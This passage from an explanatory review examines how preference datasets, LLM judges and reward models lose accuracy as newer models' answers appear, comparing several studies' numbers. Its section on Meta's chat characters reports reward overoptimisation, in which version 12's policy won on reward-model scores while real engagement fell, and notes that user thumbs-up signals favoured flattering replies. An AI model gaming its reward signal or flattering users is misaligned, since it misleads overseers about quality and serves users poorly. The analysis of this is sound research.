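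Skywork's lead on the benchmark didn't produce better policies when the reinforcement learning prompts came from another dataset. Malik and colleagues used two reward models trained only on Skywork's data to train policies on Tülu 3's prompts. The reward models scored 65.6 and 66.7 on RewardBench 2, and their policies averaged 58.5 and 57.0. A reward model trained on Tülu 3's own pairs scored 49.8 on the benchmark, but its policy averaged 60.2.

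## Judges trained on older models' answers and tested on newer ones

Melikidze and colleagues tested their reward models mostly on answers from 2023 and 2024 models, so they could have missed signs of ageing. A direct test requires training two copies of the same judge, one on answers from older models and the other on answers from newer ones.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on older models' answers and tested them on newer models' answers. The judges are generative reward models, which evaluate answers in writing.

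### One right and one wrong answer from the same model

The questions came from two public collections. DeepScaleR has 40,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from fields such as law, psychology and engineering. The correct answers were known, so no person or model had to label the pairs, and an outdated labeller's mistakes can't affect the results.

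Nine open models answered each question twenty times. On the mathematics problems, four models were correct 17% to 26% of the time, and the other five were correct 42% to 50% of the time. The weaker models are mostly older. They came out between June and October 2024, and the stronger ones came out between September 2024 and March 2025. Singh and colleagues use the weaker group to represent past models and the stronger group to represent future ones.

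Each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. As in Zhang and colleagues' image data, this keeps a judge from ranking answers by recognising which model wrote them. Questions that a model answered always correctly or always incorrectly in twenty attempts can't supply such a pair, so they are excluded. This left 36% to 65% of the mathematics problems, depending on the model. The older and newer test sets cover the same questions.

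The judges were Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. Three older models and three newer ones supplied the pairs for each judge, and no judge trained on its own answers. Each mathematics training set has 70,000 pairs.

GPT-4o wrote several evaluations of every training pair, and Singh and colleagues used the known answer to identify which evaluations reached the right verdict. They then trained the judges in three ways. With SFT, a judge learned to imitate the evaluations that reached the right verdict. With DPO, those evaluations were the chosen texts, and the ones with a wrong verdict were the rejected texts. The third method added the SFT and DPO losses. Applying each method to three models produced nine judges trained on older answers and nine trained on newer ones.

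### How to measure an outdated judge

Singh and colleagues showed the judges every test pair in both orders to guard against position bias. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct answer both times. A judge that guessed at random would score 25%, and one that always picked the first answer would score zero.

Let *A*<sub>new</sub>(*J*<sub>old</sub>) be the accuracy on newer answers of a judge trained on older ones, and likewise for the other combinations. The three main measures are then:

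$$\text{Change on new answers} = A_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{old}}) - A_{\text{old}}(J_{\text{old}})$$

$$\text{Retraining gain} = A_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{new}}) - A_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{old}})$$

$$\text{Change on old answers} = A_{\text{old}}(J_{\text{new}}) - A_{\text{old}}(J_{\text{old}})$$

Here are the scores of Ministral 8B on mathematics after training with SFT and DPO combined:

| | Tested on older answers | Tested on newer answers |
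|---|---|---|
| Trained on older answers | 56.72% | 53.26% |
| Trained on newer answers | 58.82% | 60.86% |

The judge trained on older models' answers scored 3.5 points lower on newer answers than on older ones. A retrained judge, meaning a fresh copy of the model trained only on newer answers, beat it by 7.6 points on the newer test set and, in this case, by 2.1 points on the older one.

### Results on mathematics

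The table gives the three measures, in percentage points, for every mathematics judge. The rows marked "none" show how well the same models judged without any training.

| Judge | Training | Change on new answers | Retraining gain | Change on old answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | −3.0 | | |
| | SFT | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| | Both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
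| Ministral 8B | None | −4.7 | | |
| | SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
| | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
| | Both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | None | −2.7 | | |
| | SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |
| | Both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 |

All nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, and retraining helped all nine. The retrained judges lost at most 3.3 points on older answers, and three of them improved. Each test has about 2,500 pairs, so chance could move a score by a point or so. The smallest gains from retraining may be noise, but chance is unlikely to have made all nine positive.

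The paper's main text attributes the gain of 7.6 points to the 24B judge trained with DPO and concludes that larger judges benefit more from retraining with DPO. In the detailed results, that judge gained only 4.4 points, about the same as Ministral 8B with the same method and less than Llama 3.1 8B. So on mathematics, the benefit of retraining didn't clearly grow with the judge's size.

### Outdated judges or harder pairs?

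The first measure compares scores on two different sets of pairs, so it is less direct evidence of ageing than it seems. If newer models' mistakes are harder to spot, any judge will do worse on the newer pairs, even one trained on recent data.

The untrained models, which had learned nothing from either set of pairs, also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the newer answers. Their average drop was 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the trained judges. The harder pairs could therefore explain the whole average decline, although a three-point drop may not mean quite the same for a judge that gets 30% of pairs right as for one that gets 60%.

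In a separate study, *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had fifteen models check one another's answers without seeing the solutions, and found a likely reason. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3 32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. This also affects anyone who adds newer answers to a preference dataset, because a judge that labelled the old answers reliably may mislabel many of the new ones.

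The retraining gain is not affected by this problem because both judges were tested on the same pairs. Most of the gain on mathematics seems to come from training on answers like those in the test. If answers from stronger models were better training material for any purpose, the retrained judges should also have improved on older answers, but they lost 1.1 points on average.

That could also explain why newer answers to UltraFeedback's prompts didn't by themselves improve the reward models of Melikidze and colleagues, who tested mostly on older answers. If Singh and colleagues had tested only on older answers, they would have concluded that updating the mathematics data was slightly harmful.

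### What the older answers still taught

Averaged over the nine combinations of judge and method, accuracy on newer mathematics answers was 31.6% without training, 50.9% after training on older answers and 55.0% after training on newer ones. Training on older answers therefore produced about 83% of the improvement from training on newer ones.

The share varied a lot. It was less than half for Llama 3.1 8B trained with DPO and nearly all for the same model trained with SFT. SFT judges generally had little to gain from newer answers, but they were also the weakest or nearly the weakest, so this is not a reason to prefer SFT.

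On MMLU-Pro, Singh and colleagues trained only Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. The judges trained on older answers scored 0.1 to 1.8 points lower on newer ones, and retraining raised their scores by 1.3 to 4.4 points. On average, the untrained models' scores again fell by at least as much as the trained judges' scores. Training on the older answers produced about 84% of the improvement, almost exactly the same share as on mathematics.

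Retrained judges also improved by an average of 0.7 points on older MMLU-Pro answers, so newer answers may have been somewhat better training material in general. Singh and colleagues attribute the smaller effects to the subject, because MMLU-Pro depends more on knowledge and less on long reasoning. The amount of data may also matter, since the MMLU-Pro training sets have only 10,000 pairs, a seventh as many as the mathematics sets.

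### New questions

Judges are also used on questions that were not in their training data. To measure the effect of unfamiliar questions, Singh and colleagues made a second test set with questions from the training data but new answers. All the results above are for questions that were not in the training data.

This table shows accuracy on newer mathematics answers, averaged over the nine judges:

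| | Questions not in training | Questions from training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on older answers | 50.9% | 53.9% |
| Trained on newer answers | 55.0% | 60.1% |

Familiar questions raised the old judges' accuracy by 3.0 points and the retrained judges' by 5.1. The familiar and unfamiliar questions seem equally hard, because the untrained models averaged 31.6% on both. Judges with both newer training answers and familiar questions were 9.2 points more accurate than judges with neither.

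The largest judge, Mistral Small 24B, depended most on familiar questions. When trained on newer answers with DPO or the combined method, it scored nine to ten points lower on new questions than on familiar ones, possibly because it had memorised more of the solutions. A judge that has memorised the answer to a problem can check a new attempt without following the reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, the trained judges scored 1.1 to 4.5 points lower on new questions.

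The effect may well be smaller for ordinary preference data, because a request for a poem or travel advice has no single answer to memorise. Still, it's a reason to keep the prompts when updating a dataset, if developers will train the policy on the same prompts. Malik and colleagues also got better policies when the reward model had trained on prompts like those used in reinforcement learning.

### Continued training

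Instead of starting again, a developer can take the old judge and train it further on newer answers. Singh and colleagues tried this with the three mathematics judges trained with DPO. The old judges had made three passes through the older pairs, and they now made one more through the newer pairs. The table compares them with the old and the fully retrained judges:

| Judge | Tested on | Older answers only | Older, then newer | Newer answers only |
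|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Newer answers | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | Newer answers | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Newer answers | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Older answers | 39.4% | 40.1% | 39.6% |
| Ministral 8B | Older answers | 56.4% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Older answers | 68.6% | 66.8% | 66.3% |

In Singh and colleagues' own tests on newer answers, judges retrained from scratch still scored 3.7 to 4.3 points higher than judges given continued training. This contradicts their conclusion that continued training largely removes the advantage of retraining from scratch.

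The mistake seems to come from a chart in which the "refresh advantage", the paper's term for the gain from retraining, falls to 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points. These values match the improvement of the continued judges over the old ones, so for Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B the extra training achieved almost nothing on newer answers. The text instead explains the values as the remaining advantage of retraining from scratch, which would make small numbers a good result.

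They also find that continued training gives a better balance between old and new answers. The gap between Mistral Small 24B's scores on older and newer answers shrank from 3.2 points to 0.8, but about 70% of the reduction came from a drop in its score on older answers.

Continued training may have done badly because there was too little of it. The continued judges were trained on the newer pairs once, while the retrained ones went through them three times. The continued judges also had a higher value of the constant in DPO's loss (1.0 instead of 0.1), which keeps a model closer to its starting point. With the lower value, Llama 3.1 8B improved to 38.4% on newer answers, but the other two fell to 53.1% and 62.4%, below where they had started. Singh and colleagues didn't try training on a mix of older and newer pairs, as a developer adding new pairs to an existing dataset probably would.

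### From trained judges to preference datasets

The experiment can't separate a model's age from its strength. The older models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, while the newer ones have up to 70 billion and solve about twice as many of the mathematics problems. Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B are the same size and came out three months apart, but the first solved 24% of the problems and the second 42%. A judge trained on answers from a strong 2024 model might accurately assess answers from a newer model of similar strength. In that case, developers should match the strength of the source models to that of the policy, and release dates would matter little.

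The oldest and newest models in the two groups are also at most nine months apart. UltraFeedback's source models are about three years older than a policy from late 2026. The loss over three years could be much larger, but scaling up the nine-month figure would be guesswork.

Ordinary preference datasets could go out of date faster than these pairs. Most such datasets compare answers from different models, and a reward model that has learned to recognise the stronger models' style may fail once every model writes that way. AI-rated datasets also contain their judge's errors. Updating one might yield less than the average gain of 4.1 points that Singh and colleagues reported, because the judge would have to label harder pairs.

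A judge that writes an evaluation can work through a problem before it decides, while an ordinary reward model produces its score directly. The reward model may therefore rely more on surface features of the answers and lose more accuracy when those features change. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with ordinary reward models for text.

### A reward model for newer images

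The closest parallel involving reward models that output a score comes from image generation. *HPSv3++* (2026) updates HPSv3, a reward model trained on human comparisons of images from earlier generators. The researchers had Qwen-Image, a newer generator, produce six images for each of about 185,000 prompts. People compared pairs of these images, either on how they looked or on how well they matched the prompt. Both images in each pair came from the same model, as in Singh and colleagues' data.

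The researchers continued training on the new pairs, with a safeguard against forgetting the old ones. At each step they calculated two gradients, which give the direction in which to change the network's weights: *g*<sub>new</sub> from a batch of new pairs and *g*<sub>old</sub> from a batch of old ones. If the two conflicted, meaning that their dot product was negative, they removed the conflicting part from the new gradient:

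$$g = g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{old}}}{\lVert g_{\text{old}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{old}}$$

Suppose a network has only two weights. Training on the new pairs would change them by (3, −1), and training on the old pairs would change them by (0, 2). These changes move the second weight in opposite directions, so the rule reduces the new pairs' change to (3, 0). The reward model still learns from the new pairs, but only in ways that don't directly undo what it learned from the old ones.

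Accuracy on the new pairs rose from 67.2% to 74.7% for looks and from 67.4% to 79.8% for matching the prompt. On the old test it fell only from 77.6% to 76.5%. This is much better than Singh and colleagues got from continued training, but the researchers didn't report results for the same training without the safeguard.

The starting point was also a version of HPSv3 rebuilt on a newer base model. The original HPSv3 scored 74.5% and 73.3% on the same new pairs, and measuring from those scores would reduce the gains to 0.2 and 6.5 points. That comparison probably understates the gains, because the researchers had used the original to clean the data. They dropped a human label when both HPSv3 and a second model disagreed with it, which removed some of HPSv3's errors from the test.

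*HPSv3++* also suggests a way to detect an outdated reward model without new labels, by measuring how much its scores vary among images for the same prompt. Before training on the new pairs, the standard deviation was 3.53 for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old generator covered by the original training data, and 2.79 for images from the newer Qwen-Image. After training, the figures were 3.65 and 5.63. A low standard deviation may only mean that the images are about equally good. But the figure for Qwen-Image roughly doubled after training, so the old reward model had probably been missing differences between those images.

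Developers could run the same check on a text reward model by scoring several answers from a current policy, but they would still need some fresh labels to know whether it ranks them correctly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes Meta's chat characters, uses such labels to test reward models on preference data from later months.

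## Meta's chat characters: reward models tested on later months' data

Meta runs AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between January 2024 and April 2025, its researchers built fifteen versions of the language model behind them. They collected new preference labels throughout, and later published how well four of their reward models ranked preference pairs from other months. Human annotators provided the labels, so the results bear on how preference data age in general, not on AI ratings. The annotators also judged mainly how engaging a reply was, which is more subjective than whether a solution is correct.

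### How one version leads to the next

Meta calls the process CharacterFlywheel. Each round has roughly these steps:

1. The researchers sample recent conversations from users and internal testers, after safety and privacy checks.
2. Annotators compare replies to the same conversation and choose the more engaging one.
3. The researchers train a new reward model on all the labels collected so far.
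4. They train Llama 3.1 70B with SFT, partly on replies that the reward model scored highest among several candidates. A little DPO follows, and then reinforcement learning with the reward model.
5. About 10% of users get the new version for a week, and the researchers compare them with another 10% who keep the current one.

Once released, the new version produces the conversations for the next round. The first seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024, so their conversations were mostly with testers.

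Meta had used a similar cycle for *Llama 2* (2023), an earlier family of chat models, collecting a new batch of human labels every week. Its developers warned that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on answers from a newer version of the chat model, so they collected preference pairs from the latest version before each new round of training.

### Four reward models and four batches

The test on later data covers autumn 2024. Each reward model trained on everything up to the date of its last batch. The pairs are of two kinds. In static chats, the conversation before the two replies is fixed. In interactive chats, the annotator talks to the models and picks a reply at every turn. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the annotators, where guessing would score 50%:

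| Chats | Trained on data up to | 23 September | 18 October | 18 November | 29 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| | 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| | 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| | 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |
| Interactive | 23 September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| | 18 October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
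| | 18 November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| | 29 December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The September model scored 72.5% on static chats from its own batch and 57.2% on the batch dated 25 days later. Since guessing gets half the pairs right, the drop is larger than it looks. The share of accuracy above chance that a reward model loses is

$$\frac{A_{\text{own}}-A_{\text{next}}}{A_{\text{own}}-50}$$

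where *A*<sub>own</sub> is its accuracy on its latest training batch and *A*<sub>next</sub> its accuracy on the following one, both in percent. For the September model this is 15.3 / 22.5, or 68%. On interactive chats, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, a loss of 97%.

| Reward model | Days until next batch | Lost on static chats | Lost on interactive chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 25 | 68% | 97% |
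| October | 31 | 74% | 93% |
| November | 41 | 47% | 64% |

This loss is far worse than any in the controlled tests of old judges on new answers, but it didn't grow with time. On static chats, the September model did as well on the December batch, 97 days later, as on the October one. The November model had the longest wait for its next batch and lost the least. The October model had newer data than the September one but was no better at ranking the November pairs. If preferences or replies had been drifting steadily, newer data should have helped. The numbers look more like a sharp difference between batches a reward model has trained on and batches it hasn't.

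### What else changed between batches

Harder pairs are one possible cause. As the *Llama 2* policies improved, annotators saw more pairs of nearly equal answers. The helpfulness reward model ranked such pairs correctly 54.7% of the time, compared with 80.7% for pairs with a clear winner. Harder pairs probably don't explain the results for the chat characters, because reward models trained on the later batches ranked those batches at least about as well as the September model ranked its own. On static chats, adding the newest batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 points. Singh and colleagues saw an average gain of about four points from retraining.

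Meta's batches could differ in almost everything, whereas Singh and colleagues kept the questions and the standard for a correct answer the same. Version 9 of Meta's product, released on 11 September, let users ask for images, and version 10, released on 30 September, could add images to a conversation without being asked. Annotators working on the October batch may therefore have seen kinds of conversation that hardly existed in September. Meta also collected pairs to fix particular faults, such as a reward model that favoured English replies to people writing in Hindi.

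The annotators' instructions are a less likely cause. Meta's researchers kept them mostly constant and say this is why old and new labels didn't conflict. They changed the instructions after version 12, which used too many emojis. If that change affected the December batch, it can't have done much damage, because the loss from November to December was the smallest.

Pairs in one batch may also share characters, users or annotators, which would make a reward model score higher on its own batch than on other pairs from the same weeks. Singh and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested their judges on familiar questions.

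The training cycle itself may have made the reward models less accurate. Suppose a reward model overrates cheerful replies. The policy it trains learns to be cheerful all the time, so in the next batch few pairs differ in cheerfulness, and most differ in ways the reward model hadn't learned to judge. Its accuracy falls because developers used it to train a policy, and the drop could happen within days. A reward model trained on a downloaded dataset would have the same problem once somebody trained a policy with it, however new the dataset was.

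*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a remedy for this last problem that needs no new labels. As the policy changes, the researchers retrain the reward model on the old pairs, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is more likely to write than the original one was. In their experiments on summarization and chat, this produced better policies than the usual method. But the method requires the probability that the original policy gave to every answer. Nobody outside the companies that own the models can calculate those probabilities for a dataset like UltraFeedback, which includes answers from several closed models.

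### Losses in both directions of time

A reward model can lose this much accuracy simply by moving to a different dataset, even an older one. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others. Their main subject was learning from a weaker model's labels, but for comparison they also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the original labels of three datasets about helpfulness:

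| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful (2022) | Tested on UltraFeedback (2023) | Tested on HelpSteer3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 71.5% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 77.3% | 71.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 73.5% | 79.3% |

The reward model trained on Anthropic's data scored 11.6 points lower on HelpSteer3's pairs than the one trained on HelpSteer3, which in turn scored 11.7 points lower on Anthropic's pairs. Across all three pairs of datasets, models trained on the older set trailed by an average of 8.5 points on the newer one, and models trained on the newer set trailed by 7.8 on the older one. With Qwen3 8B in place of Llama, the averages were 8.5 and 8.9. The datasets differ in their prompts, answers and labelling rules, and Le and colleagues caution that they can't separate these causes from their results. But if age were the main cause, old data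 should do clearly worse on new pairs than new data does on old pairs, and the average gaps were similar in both directions.

The table also shows an encouraging result for AI ratings, since the reward model trained on UltraFeedback still agreed with human choices in HelpSteer3 71.3% of the time. That is about 73% of the above-chance accuracy of a reward model trained on HelpSteer3 itself. By comparison, Meta's September model kept only 32% of its above-chance accuracy on static chats after less than a month.

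Meta could have run a similar check by training a reward model on the December batch alone and testing it on September's pairs. A score near 57% would have suggested that the batches were simply different. The published results can't show whether they were, because all of Meta's later reward models had also trained on the earlier batches.

### What old labels were still worth

Adding new data barely reduced accuracy on old batches. The December reward model scored 74.2% on static chats from September, slightly higher than the September model did. With later reward models, accuracy on an old batch never fell more than two points below its level when that batch was new.

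This shows that old and new labels can go into one reward model without conflict. The old labels may also have helped with the new pairs, since accuracy on the latest batch rose as the data accumulated, from 72.5% in September to 74.2% in December on static chats and from 60.8% to 66.9% on interactive ones. But Meta reports no reward model trained only on the newest batch, so this can't be confirmed.

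*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared the two options in a small simulation, in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human annotators. In each of four rounds, this model labelled pairs of answers from the latest policy. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on the labels and used it to train a new policy. Policies did best when the small reward model was trained on the pairs from every round, and worse when it was trained only on the newest ones.

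Part of the advantage came from having more data. When Wolf and colleagues kept the number of pairs constant, a mixture from all rounds was still slightly better than the newest pairs alone, so old pairs were about as useful as new ones. However, their simulated annotator used fixed standards, and all the prompts came from one collection. Combining real labels gathered over a year might work less well.

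The *Llama 2* developers had a similar experience with old answers. When they trained their third version only on answers from the second, it got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. Adding back the best answers from all earlier versions fixed the problem. The developers also kept public preference datasets in the reward model's training data after they had more than a million pairs of their own, because they saw no sign that the public data did harm.

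### Old conversations as prompts

Unlike single questions, prompts for a chat character include the character's earlier replies, so they go out of date when the character's model changes. Meta's researchers trained the same model twice with reinforcement learning, once on recent conversations with the latest version and once on conversations with earlier versions. In a test with users, the model trained on recent conversations had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. Breadth is the share of days on which people use the characters, averaged over users, and depth is how much they use them if they use them at all.

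A policy can copy an outdated style from old replies in its prompts. In another experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so that it could not reward them. The policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. They conclude that the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. A developer who reuses old multi-turn prompts may therefore want to clean or regenerate the model's earlier replies as well as the final answers.

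### The failure of version 12

Meta's researchers also track how often the reward model scores a new version's reply above the previous version's reply to the same prompt, which they call the win rate. For version 12, released on 25 November 2024, the win rate on user traffic rose to 70.7%, the biggest improvement since the launch by the reward model's scores. But engagement depth fell by 2.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5.6% to −0.2%, and breadth hardly changed.

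| Version | Win rate on user traffic | Win rate on internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.09% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.12% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.41% | +5.0% |

The researchers attribute this to reinforcement learning pushing the policy towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. They should have noticed the problem when the win rate on internal traffic fell to 43.7%. They now treat a large difference between the two win rates as a warning sign, and aim for a win rate of about 60%, with a limit of 65%.

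They write that versions 13 to 15 kept to these limits, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic and brought the largest increase in breadth of any version. Version 11 was also above 65% and did very well. The difference between the two win rates separates the failure, version 12, from the successes much better. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for the others in the table. With only one failure, any exact threshold is a guess.

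Old labels probably didn't cause the failure. All four batches are dated a week before a release, with the November batch dated exactly a week before version 12's, so version 12 was very likely trained with a reward model that had the newest labels available. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, four rounds of retraining on fresh labels reduced this kind of failure but didn't eliminate it.

Checking a reward model against fresh human labels is also difficult, because one person's choice between two chat replies is very noisy. Meta had three annotators label the same pairs from user traffic. Training a reward model on these data barely changed its agreement with single labels, which went from 59.0% to between 58.9% and 60.2%, but raised its accuracy on pairs where all three annotators agreed from 66.8% to about 71%. A team that tests an old reward model on pairs with only one label each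 could easily miss a difference of that size.

Users' reactions would be a cheaper source of fresh labels, and Meta tried predicting whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. But people seldom gave a thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question, and often gave one at the end of a chat, when the character was saying something flattering. After version 12, the researchers decided to use these predictions only as extra scores when choosing replies for SFT, and not to train the policy on them directly.

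## Llama 3 and Zephyr: when a model's own answers are better training data

Meta's researchers could pay for new human labels every few weeks. A developer with a downloaded dataset can get fresh pairs more cheaply by having the policy answer the old prompts and a judge label the answers. Whether these on-policy pairs work better than the old ones depends on how good the policy already is.

### The same pairs, three policies

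Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of data on three small models in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*. Llama 3 8B Instruct had gone through Meta's full training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. They used Zephyr 7B after SFT but before the DPO training on UltraFeedback that made it well known. Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, had only been pre-trained, so they first gave it the same kind of SFT as Zephyr.

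The static data were about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. For the on-policy data, each model answered the same prompts twice. A small ranking model called PairRM labelled both sets, replacing GPT-4's labels on the old pairs, so a difference between judges can't explain the results. The table shows length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2 after one round of DPO:

| Policy | Before DPO | After UltraFeedback's pairs | After pairs of its own answers |
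|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Llama 3 gained about three times as much from training on its own answers as from training on UltraFeedback's (9.5 points against 3.1). Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own answers (5.6 points against 12.7), and Phi-2 got slightly worse.

Sun and colleagues then trained each resulting model for a second round. Zephyr reached 33.3 with UltraFeedback first and its own answers second, compared with 23.8 for two rounds of UltraFeedback and 19.2 for two rounds of its own answers. UltraFeedback had been the better choice for the first round, but after training on it once, Zephyr gained more from its own answers. Repetition may explain part of this, since the second round of UltraFeedback apparently reused the same pairs. But the version of Zephyr that started with its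 own answers still gained more from UltraFeedback than from another round of its own answers (8.5 points against 5.5).

### Variety first, quality later

Sun and colleagues explain this by describing two stages, preference injection and preference fine-tuning. In the first, the policy seldom writes anything the judge would rate highly, so it learns little from comparing its own answers and needs varied ones from other sources. In the second, it writes good answers fairly often and benefits more from high-quality pairs.

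They tested this on Zephyr with a third dataset, in which Llama 3 wrote both answers to every prompt. These pairs are static for Zephyr, but like on-policy pairs, each contains two similar answers from one model. The answers are also better than UltraFeedback's. After correction for length, GPT-4 Turbo preferred a random Llama 3 answer to UltraFeedback's chosen one 58.8% of the time.

| Zephyr's gain from | Starting after SFT | Starting after a round of UltraFeedback |
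|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's pairs | +12.7 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3's answers | +5.4 | +8.6 |
| Its own answers | +5.6 | +12.5 |

In the first round, Llama 3's answers helped Zephyr no more than Zephyr's own did, so good answers alone were not enough. In the second round, Llama 3's answers helped much more than UltraFeedback's. Zephyr's own answers helped even more, although Llama 3 was the better model at that point, so which model wrote the answers seems to matter as well as their quality. Without the length correction, however, Zephyr won about 37% of comparisons whether it was trained on its own answers or Llama 3's.

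The evidence for variety is weaker. Sun and colleagues measure variety by the difference between the log-probabilities a model gives the two answers in a pair. This captures how unlike the two answers are, not how many kinds of answer the dataset contains. The first stage may therefore be another case of the quality gap that Geng and colleagues studied, because two answers from a weak policy are often about equally bad, while UltraFeedback's pairs usually come from two different models.

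Zephyr may also have needed training data with fuller answers than its own. Its answers averaged 824 characters before DPO, 1,278 after training on pairs of its own answers, and 1,903 after training on UltraFeedback's pairs.

### Predicting which data will work better

Sun and colleagues also propose a test that a developer can run before training. The policy answers 2,000 prompts twice, and PairRM compares each of these answers with each of the dataset's two answers to the same prompt, for four comparisons per prompt. If the policy's answers win more than half of all comparisons, the developer should train on them. Otherwise, the developer should train on the dataset's pairs.

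The reasoning starts from an imaginary writer, π_G, whose habits match the judge's preferences exactly:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1) - \log \pi_G(y_2)\big) = \frac{\pi_G(y_1)}{\pi_G(y_1)+\pi_G(y_2)}$$

An imaginary writer can represent the judge's preferences. If the judge prefers one answer to another with odds of three to one, the writer produces it three times as often. The best training answers should come from whichever source is closest to this writer. Nobody can calculate how likely a source like UltraFeedback is to produce a given answer, so Sun and colleagues assume that each of the two sources being compared is more likely to write its own answers than the other's. Under that assumption, a source agrees with the judge about a pair whenever its own answer wins, so the source with more wins is treated as the closer one.

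Llama 3's answers won 62% of their comparisons with UltraFeedback's, Zephyr's won 40% and Phi-2's won 23%. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's won 66%. (The paper's formula for this score puts the dataset's wins in the numerator, but the results only make sense if the policy's wins go there.) Including the second rounds and two more models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B, the test was right about which data was better in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers, when it won 58% of the comparisons but still gained more from UltraFeedback.

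That record is less impressive than it looks, because nine of the 15 cases involve Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia, which never scored above 10 on AlpacaEval 2, and the two kinds of data often gave results less than a point apart. A simpler rule, chosen with hindsight, would have got all 15 right, since a model's own answers worked better for every policy that started above 20 on the benchmark and old pairs worked better for every policy that started below 14.

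With SLiC-HF, an alternative to the DPO loss, the test was right in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, Llama 3 won 66% of the comparisons after a round of training on UltraFeedback, but training on its own answers then cut its score from 28.9 to 12.7.

The test takes about 3% of the compute needed for one pass through the training data. Its result depends on the dataset and the judge as much as on the policy, so a dataset can be stale for Llama 3 while still useful for Zephyr. A policy from late 2026 would presumably produce better answers than UltraFeedback's in most comparisons. The old pairs might still help it, as they helped Llama 3 a little, but training on its own answers would probably help more.

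### Old pairs that the policy could have written

A developer can also look for old pairs that resemble the policy's own answers. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, did this using perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. They found the perplexity level that 95% of their 7B policy's own answers stayed below, then kept an old pair only if both of its answers were under that limit.

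In side-by-side comparisons, DPO on about 200,000 unfiltered pairs produced a policy that beat the starting model 57 to 43. With the filtered pairs, the result was 64 to 36, which matched the result from 11,000 new pairs of the policy's own answers, each labelled by three people. But the filtered set had 380,000 pairs and drew on Nectar as well as Kutalev and Markoff's own data. They didn't train on the same mixture without the filter, so the added data may account for some of the gain.

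They had less success with reward models. They trained one on answers from GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and other models, and it agreed with human labels on their own policy's answers only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A later version of the reward model shows what may have gone wrong. On summaries from the same sources as its training data, it picked the better one 78% of the time when that was the longer one and 59% when it was the shorter. On the policy's own summaries, it did so 72% of the time when the better one was longer and 34% when it was shorter. The reward model had learned something besides length, but little of it seems to have carried over to the policy's summaries.

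### How training a policy spoils its reward model

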